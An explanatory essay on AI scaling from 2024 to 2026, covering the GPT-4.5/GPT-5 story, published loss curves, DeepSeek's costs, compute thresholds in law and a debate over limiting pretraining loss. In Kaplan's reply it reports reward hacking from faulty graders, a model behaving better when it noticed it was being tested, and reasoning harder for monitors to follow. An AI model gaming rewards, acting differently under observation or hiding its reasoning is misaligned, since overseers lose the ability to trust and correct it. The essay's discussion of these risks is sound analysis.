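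OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch argues that it lacked the time. These methods need many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model because the model has to attempt each task so many times. They also need tasks and data that people have to prepare. OpenAI was under pressure to release a model soon, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and some people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023. So it scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result as GPT-5.

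Epoch AI did not expect developers to be able to keep scaling up post-training with little added compute. It cited an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that began at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months, and each further tripling would add substantially to total training compute. Epoch concluded that post-training could not go on growing this fast for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

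This account is an inference from outside OpenAI, but it fits the loss figures the company published a year later. It also corrects an error that the version numbers encouraged. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If OpenAI had called it GPT-5, the public would have judged the next generation in February 2025 by a large model without reasoning, and the August release would have had a different name and perhaps a better reception.

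### The shortage of chips

A hundredfold increase would have taken GPT-5 to about 10²⁷ FLOP. Transformer compares this to repeating GPT-2's whole training run a million times. You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that such a run would need at least 200,000, and probably more. OpenAI would have had to commit about half its chips for three months while also needing them to serve users and run experiments. He thinks that would have been "pretty irresponsible". Altman had said at the launch of GPT-4.5 that the company was out of chips.

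The old pace of scaling was bound to become hard to sustain. If each version uses 100 times the compute of the last and appears two years later, capacity has to grow tenfold every year, which You considers unrealistic. With three years between versions, it has to grow a little under fivefold a year, which he thinks might be feasible. Some people expected GPT-5 on the old schedule, with the old increase in size, but nobody had the hardware to build it.

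Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but they did not produce the best models. People who concluded from the chatbots of 2025 that scaling had stopped working were therefore mostly judging models trained with not much more compute than GPT-4.

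The exceptions are the sceptics' best evidence. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch says that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth likewise used a great deal of compute without clearly beating the best models. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result" and lacked the better methods that its rivals were developing. If he is right, these models are evidence that compute alone improves a model less than compute combined with better data and training methods, but not that compute alone brings no improvement.

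### Gemini 3 and after

The first prominent contradiction of these reports came from Google on 18 November 2025, when it released Gemini 3 Pro. Oriol Vinyals, one of the Gemini project's leaders, wrote on X that the model had improved because of better pretraining and better post-training. Contrary to "the popular belief that scaling is over", he said, the team had achieved "a drastic jump" in pretraining and saw "no walls in sight". Vinyals had co-written the 2014 paper that NeurIPS was honouring when Sutskever gave his talk.

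Google published no loss or compute figures to support this. A company was describing its own product, and the model's benchmark scores could not separate the two kinds of training. Readers had about as much reason to believe Vinyals in November 2025 as they had had to believe the anonymous OpenAI employees a year earlier. But the models kept getting better, as the successive leaders on the index of Epoch AI show:

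| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The best score rose by 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then by 12.5 points in the next ten months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of the four measures of ability it examined. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the faster trend on Epoch's index began when people were saying that pretraining was hitting a wall.

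### The loss curves

None of this settled whether pretraining itself had stalled, because outsiders could see only finished models until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures. Kaplan published Anthropic's on 4 December.

OpenAI's chart plots pretraining loss, labelled log-perplexity, against the date of release or evaluation. It runs from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model in November 2026. The loss falls slowly for more than three years and then steeply. In an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the points and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

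Anthropic's chart also plots loss against time, beginning with Claude 1 in March 2023. Each company uses its own text and units, so the shapes can be compared but the heights can't, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported many of the individual figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve, revealing three generations of very strong internal models"):

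| Developer | Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
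| | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's curve bends less than OpenAI's. Its models' loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by 0.025 in seven months, about twice the earlier rate.

Both curves have a flat stretch in the period when people were writing about a wall, so the employees who spoke to reporters in 2024 were describing a real plateau. Three successive Sonnet models from Anthropic had the same loss. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

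GPT-4.5 was the exception to that flat stretch. It predicted the test code better than GPT-4o, and by Mowshowitz's reading OpenAI's main line of models did not reach a similar loss until GPT-5.5 in April 2026. So the model that the public took as proof that scaling had failed was the one release of the period in which a larger base model clearly predicted text better. GPT-5.5 also shows how much else had changed by then, because a version of it led Epoch's index even though its pretraining loss was about the same as GPT-4.5's.

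### What the curves leave open

The charts have time on the horizontal axis, whereas a scaling law has compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes OpenAI's figures as support for his view that pretraining never stalled for good, but says he would still love to see the same chart plotted against training compute. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the steep fall in 2026 came from larger runs, better text or better methods, or whether GPT-4.5 had a higher loss than predicted. GPT-4.5's loss was about 3% lower than GPT-4o's, which could put it on the predicted curve or above it, depending on how much compute it used and how predictable OpenAI's code is.

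Another weakness is that the test text was OpenAI's own code. Toby Ord objected that recent models have trained on more code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov tested a version of this objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of their base models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures were strongly correlated, and his results changed little depending on which one he used. That weakens the objection, though closed models might behave differently.

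A change of tokenizer could also distort the early part of OpenAI's chart. Mowshowitz is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose a model's losses on a 1,000-token file add up to 900, an average of 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer divides the file into 900 longer tokens and the total loss stays the same, the average rises to 1.00, although the model predicts the file just as well as before. Failing to correct for this could hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it could not explain a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI had little held-out text to test on.

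It is also easy to read too much into the steep part of the curve. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a simple explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while it accumulated research and chips. In this account, OpenAI finished a base model nicknamed Spud around March 2026 that used those two years of research, then trained larger ones in quick succession. gw thinks any other explanation has to improve on this one. If this is right, part of the fall in loss in 2026 is delayed progress. Over the two and a half years from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of about 0.057 a year, which is more than twice the rate METR found before 2026 but about a third of the rate since. This average may be a better guide to what OpenAI can sustain.

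机器之心 reports that METR observed capability scores did not speed up nearly as much as the fall in OpenAI's loss. A larger drop in loss between releases also does not always bring a much larger gain in score. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by only 0.002 and the score on Anthropic's index rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011 and the score rose by 4.8. As with GPT-4o and o3, pretraining loss does not reflect changes made to a model after pretraining.

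### Epoch's prediction about GPT-6

Epoch forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but this can't yet be checked. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no compute figure.

The loss figures make the forecast look plausible, since GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.115 below GPT-4.5's, about four times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. But a lower loss doesn't require a larger run. According to 机器之心, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute used to train his company's models. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were the best available, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often much less. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in training methods, which is now a better indicator of a model's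 ability than the size of its training run. OpenAI may have made similar gains.

Epoch had also expected pretraining to become attractive again once chips were plentiful and post-training had lost its price advantage. OpenAI's curve turned down within six months of that forecast, so Epoch was right about the direction, though the reason remains unconfirmed. No public information contradicts You's estimate that nobody would pretrain a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. xAI may have come close, but he and others doubt it. The training run that many people imagined when they heard the name GPT-5 has probably not happened yet.

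### What was right in 2024, and what would be a wall now

The November 2024 reports that scaling had hit a wall were partly right. OpenAI's large new base model disappointed the people who built it, and the base models in the company's main products then barely improved until early 2026. Enlarging the base model was no longer the best use of additional money, and the supply of new human-written text was not keeping up with the supply of chips. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, described the situation more accurately in 2025, when he wrote that pretraining "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

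People who concluded from a pause at one or two companies that progress had halted generally were mistaken. They assumed that pretraining was the only source of progress and that the pause was due to the method itself. Most of them had no way to check either assumption, since the companies that knew the loss figures kept them secret for another two years.

If pretraining stalled permanently, models would probably keep improving, at least for a while. Ivanov estimated that open models gain 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index when the loss of the base model is held constant, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. That is about half the usual speed, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The estimate may overstate the contribution of post-training, because developers of open models can train on the output of stronger closed models, whose own base models were improving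 over the same period. If pretraining stalled everywhere, open models would lose that help.

The clearest evidence of a wall in pretraining would be several developers using ten times as much compute and getting base models whose loss was well above the level extrapolated from their smaller runs, even after they had tried better data. For AI progress in general to hit a wall, post-training would also have to stop making up for that shortfall. The best score on Epoch's index has recently risen by about 16.6 points a year, so a whole year without a new high would be strong evidence of a wall, but a few months of little progress would not. The best score rose by only 0.3 points between August and October 2025, when the most pessimistic commentary on GPT-5 was appearing, and then by nearly 5 points by mid-December.

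Once models get almost everything right on a benchmark, flat scores on it are not evidence that scaling has hit a wall. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws, so later models can't do noticeably better on either. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has stayed informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

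Developers may also slow down on purpose. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If more companies do this, loss curves could flatten in 2027 as they did in 2024, but for a different reason.

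## 2025–2026: single figures taken for the whole of training

People who judged scaling by GPT-4.5 alone were judging all of training by one part of it. Others have judged training by a single number: its cost, a count of arithmetic operations or, most recently, pretraining loss. These numbers measure real things, but investors and lawmakers have used them to answer much broader questions.

### DeepSeek's $5.576 million

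DeepSeek released V3, the base for its reasoning model R1, in December 2024. The accompanying *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists how many hours the company's Nvidia H800 chips ran and assumes that renting one costs $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Lengthening the context window | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
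| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the work would have taken about 57 days if they had all run without a break. According to the report, the total covers only the official training of V3 and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component to see what difference it makes.) The total also leaves out salaries, the price of buying the chips, and the cost of an early R1-type model whose output DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason.

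The figure became famous a month later, after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was nearly as good as OpenAI's o1, and anyone could download it. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss any American company had suffered. Six days earlier, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Many commentators concluded that American companies were wasting their money, and some concluded that US controls on chip exports to China had failed.

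They were attributing V3's cost to R1, which had gone through a further round of reinforcement learning. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in a Nature paper that this further round took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. Some headlines then made the same kind of mistake by giving $294,000 as the cost of training R1, which left out the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on. Together the two costs come to about $5.9 million, which still excludes all research costs.

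### What a laboratory spends before the final run

OpenAI's accounts for 2024 suggest how large the missing part can be. Press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors put its computing costs at $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years, and so estimated that OpenAI had used $2 billion of research computing in 2024, for a total of $5 billion on research and development.

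Most of that money did not go into final training runs. The most expensive was probably GPT-4.5's, for which Epoch estimates 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

or about 8% of the $5 billion. The other models were much cheaper. The rest paid for experiments, including trial runs that reduce the risk of a large one, and for any models OpenAI did not release. The investor documents contained projections for the last months of the year, and nobody outside the company knows exactly how it separates training from research. But the figures would have to be wrong several times over to reverse the conclusion.

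DeepSeek's $5.576 million is more fairly compared with the cost of a rival's final training run than with OpenAI's research budget, which was 900 times larger. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for its final run. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If OpenAI had paid the same price per operation as DeepSeek, GPT-4o's final run would have cost between $17 million and $85 million. Dario Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", a remark Epoch cites in its list of large models. On this basis, the final runs of DeepSeek's American rivals cost perhaps 3 to 15 times as much as its own.

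That is still a large saving, and DeepSeek had earned much of it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) credits V3's designers with three technical improvements and says that V3 used a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best open model. It also estimates that better methods and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. At that rate a tenfold saving takes about two years, and V3 came out only five months after the largest Llama 3. (Llama was an easy target, since it used all 405 billion of its parameters for every token.)

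The bill was therefore good evidence about efficiency. A company that already had DeepSeek's data, code and settings could also use it to estimate roughly what repeating the run would cost. It is no guide to the cost of discovering those settings. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's investment in chips exceeded $500 million.

The conclusion about export controls was weaker still. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first American rules, and the United States banned its sale to China only in October 2023. V3's success with those chips shows that the first rules were loose, but it is little evidence about the stricter ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. If most computing goes into experiments, a company with too few chips also takes longer to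 learn how to make its final training run cheap.

### The dispute over distillation

A training bill also leaves out the cost of any outside model whose outputs were used in training. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek responded that September, when Nature published the R1 paper. It said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that V3's pretraining data came from the web and would have included text generated by such models.

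The accusations grew more specific in February 2026, when Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. Those exchanges would contain very little text compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain V3, but a modest number of good answers could matter in post-training, which uses much smaller datasets. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 worked examples in R1's post-training.

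On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. American developers do routinely distill their own models, and the practice is not in itself illegal. The American complaint is about distilling another company's models, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their outputs to build competing products.

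An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The technical record supports the second view for DeepSeek's V3, whose savings in pretraining came largely from design changes that the company published and others could check. The record can't show which view is right for later models or for post-training, where a developer could use another company's outputs without leaving much trace.

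### Compute thresholds in law

V3 also fell below the threshold that EU law uses to identify the most powerful models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. V3's pretraining took a third of that amount, and R1's extra training added only about 5% to the chip-hours, so R1 was probably well under the threshold too. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP.

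Such rules are based on the assumption that ability rises with training compute, so a large enough count of operations identifies the models that deserve attention. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes this assumption as the belief that increasing the scale of pretraining is the path to more advanced AI. It was reasonable when lawmakers drafted the rules, but the link between compute and ability can weaken in several ways.

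A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. If the compute needed for the same ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model two years later needs only about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the threshold. The threshold still covers models that were large for their time but are no longer remarkable, such as Inflection-2 from 2023.

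Reinforcement learning can add much ability for little extra compute. Epoch AI assumed that each of OpenAI's early reasoning models, up to the preview of o3, needed between 1% and 30% of the compute of its base model. If GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, o3 would have taken at most about 4.9 × 10²⁵. Epoch's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points lower than o3 on Anthropic's index. A compute threshold between those two figures would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, the stronger model.

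The European rules for companies that modify someone else's model have a similar gap. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. By Epoch's estimate, all the training that turned GPT-4o's base model into o3 could fall below that limit.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's output, so much of the compute behind the student is counted as the teacher's. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one. If a teacher was trained on 15 trillion tokens and then generates 10 billion tokens for a student, its training took 4,500 times as much compute as generating that text. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward the student's total, but it adds almost nothing.

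The total excludes computation during use. For example, DeepSeek did no further training when it raised R1-Zero's exam score by taking the most common of 64 answers. A company can also get better results from the same weights by giving a model more time to reason or by running many copies of it together.

The threshold is also hard for outsiders to apply. By about mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it thought exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that might have. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Where developers had published too little, Epoch inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2 the method gave 4.6 times the true figure, because it counted the model's efficiency as extra compute. The method doesn't work for reasoning models. Even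 for GPT-4.5, the 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch inferred from scores conflicts with its own estimate of the chips and days involved. At the rate V3's chips achieved, that many chips would have performed about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

### Why lawmakers keep them

In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The article also reports Sam McCandlish's warning that a rule relying on that number alone can miss highly capable models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic's claim covers post-training as well as pretraining. A commenter there points out that because Anthropic said only "most", the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

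McCandlish did not ask lawmakers to drop compute thresholds. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish thinks this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

Defenders of compute thresholds have practical reasons for supporting them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treats compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and leaves the judgement of risk to later tests. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, but they can't test a model's abilities until it is trained. Auditors can also check compute use against records of chips and electricity. The cost of training keeps small firms below the thresholds. At V3's price per operation, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about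 $17 million and 10²⁶ about $170 million.

The EU's law already uses its threshold partly as a filter. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one. But the Commission can designate a smaller model only if officials learn about it in some other way.

Plans for international agreements depend more heavily on the link. Some would let researchers publish better training methods freely, on the theory that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that clusters too small for inspectors to watch may soon be enough. At V3's rate, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 39,000 H800 chips running for 90 days, and 10²⁵ takes about 3,900. The larger cluster is still easy to notice, but the smaller one is much easier to hide among ordinary data centres.

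Training compute measures the minimum resources behind a particular run, and so indicates who could have afforded it, but it is a poorer guide to what a company can do. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without a single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A rule based on a company's total compute would better reflect what the company can do, and OpenAI's 2024 figures suggest how much that total can differ from training compute.

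### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's loss curve in November 2026, partly to offer a replacement for compute as the quantity to limit in a slowdown. In September Amodei had called on developers to slow down together, but nobody had agreed on what to measure. A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute because loss reflects better data and methods as well as larger runs.

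His case starts from the claim that surprising abilities mainly emerge through progress on compression, which loss measures (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) ("OpenAI wants to measure the pace of AI by perplexity") lists some of the abilities he pairs with loss values, such as fluent conversation, which came with GPT-3.5 at a loss of about 0.99. Loss sums up general ability in one number and does not hit a ceiling as quickly as a benchmark. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when a model may have abilities that nobody has yet thought to test.

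Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the slower average rate since GPT-4o, it would take about seven to eleven months. Pachocki wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects chain-of-thought monitoring to work less well as models improve.

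He proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and himself named four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: laboratories' figures are hard to compare, loss does not correspond to particular dangers, loss leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token lower. A common limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic sooner. Measuring loss per character instead would remove that distortion if both companies used the same test text. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could assemble a shared test set fairly easily.

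### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool because laboratories can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection to using it as a limit is that it can't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5, at 0.876, and allowed o3, at 0.902, although o3 was more capable. Faisal reports that Kaplan thinks a model's loss indicates its likely minimum capability, not its maximum.

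His second objection is that developers could make loss look worse with almost no downside, since customers never see a base model's loss and nobody would complain. Kaplan mentions changes to the last phase of pretraining and training objectives other than next-token prediction. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. Because it assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, its loss on ordinary text is infinite.

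A developer could raise the loss more subtly, and with little effort, by training a base model to put 10% of its probability on a meaningless token that never occurs in real text. Every correct token would then have 0.9 times its former probability, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would go from 0.761 to 0.866, close to GPT-4.5's. Telling the software to ignore the meaningless token would restore the original model. An auditor with access to the training code would catch this, but might find it much harder to tell whether an unusual training objective was an honest choice. By contrast, a company that wanted to look weak on tests of finished models would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

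Kaplan's third objection matters most for safety. If a rule capped pretraining, laboratories would do more reinforcement learning on smaller base models, and might move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage to escape the cap. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments. A mistake in one grader can lead to reward hacking, and more training makes it worse. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to faulty environments.

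As evidence that stronger base models are safer, he gives the results of an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it noticed the test. The comparison also varies the size of the base model while keeping post-training broadly similar, so it doesn't test the case he fears, in which a small base model gets far more reinforcement learning than usual.

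Kaplan acknowledges evidence on the other side. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow. Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. Kaplan replies that monitoring models can improve along with the models they watch. The choice between the two limits therefore depends partly on which danger grows faster, hidden reasoning in stronger base models or bad habits from heavier reinforcement learning, and nobody has published a test that compares them.

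Larsen and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still favour a loss limit. They think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so a lasting slowdown would need other limits too. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when it was lifted. They still think a delay is worthwhile unless the harm from that later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and that developers could add further limits once they had agreed on one.

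Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a measure of the finished model's general ability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, an arrangement that both OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted in principle. Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" could cover most of this. The main remaining disagreement is whether a base model's loss should be enough to stop a developer before anyone knows what the model will be like after post-training.

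## 2025–2026: beliefs that progress is automatic or that models now train themselves

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about how much researchers can infer about a model's abilities from its loss. People who expect very fast progress often assume that researchers can infer nearly everything, and that a bigger training run is therefore certain to bring the next ability. Some also assume that training on one kind of task improves a model at all the others, or that models now improve themselves without people. Rapid progress since 2024 has made these beliefs seem better supported than they are.

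### What a falling loss predicts

Pachocki comes close to inferring a model's abilities from its loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he notes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics. But he could make this link only after the model had produced the mathematics, and scaling laws can't predict which ability will come next. They relate compute to the average loss over all the tokens in a test text, and most of those tokens have little to do with any particular task.

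Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that guesses among a thousand plausible numbers has a loss of 6.9 on those tokens, while one that can add has a loss of nearly 0. Learning to add therefore lowers the average loss by 0.0007. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, a drop that could come from learning 40 skills of this kind or from slightly better guesses about punctuation.

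Many tasks also require a whole answer to be right. If the answer has n tokens, the probability that the model writes all of them is

probability of the whole answer = e^(−n × average loss on the answer's tokens)

For an answer of 50 tokens, this gives:

| Average loss on the answer | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.005% |
| 0.10 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 8% |
| 0.025 | 29% |
| 0.0125 | 54% |

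The loss halves at every step, while the success rate rises from almost zero to more than half. Someone who gave the first two models a hundred questions would probably conclude that the models lacked the ability and see no sign that it was coming. A researcher who had measured the loss on those answers could have predicted the improvement, but only if they had chosen the task in advance.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often test scores follow a simple curve of the form

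score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Researchers fit a curve to results from small models and use it to forecast how larger ones will perform. Of 46 tests from an earlier study, only 18 (39%) improved predictably in this way. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fell as models grew, rose and then fell, or showed no clear trend. Results on the same test could also differ between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, followed a clean curve in one study but went up and down in another, which offered fewer answer choices.

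The relationship between loss and test performance also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two public web collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on web text, both groups followed the same curve on a common-sense test. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared to do much better on the test than RedPajama models with the same loss. OpenAI's published curve uses only loss on the company's own code, although among open models, losses on code and on other text are closely correlated.

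*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites good evidence that loss does track ability if the pretraining data stays the same, even when the model's size, design or tokenizer changes. But frontier developers keep changing their data, and Patel and Han credited better data with most of the efficiency gain they measured.

Forecasting methods are also improving. One 2025 method, described in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), trains small models with about 1% of the planned compute, predicts the large model's loss on a test's correct answers, and converts that loss into a score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a fixed curve to predict scores from the losses on individual tokens and earlier scores. Its predictions on 66 tasks were 44% better than those of the standard curves. Both methods need an existing test. Some of the regularity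 in published scores may come from training on test-like tasks, which makes scores look more predictable, according to a finding cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026).

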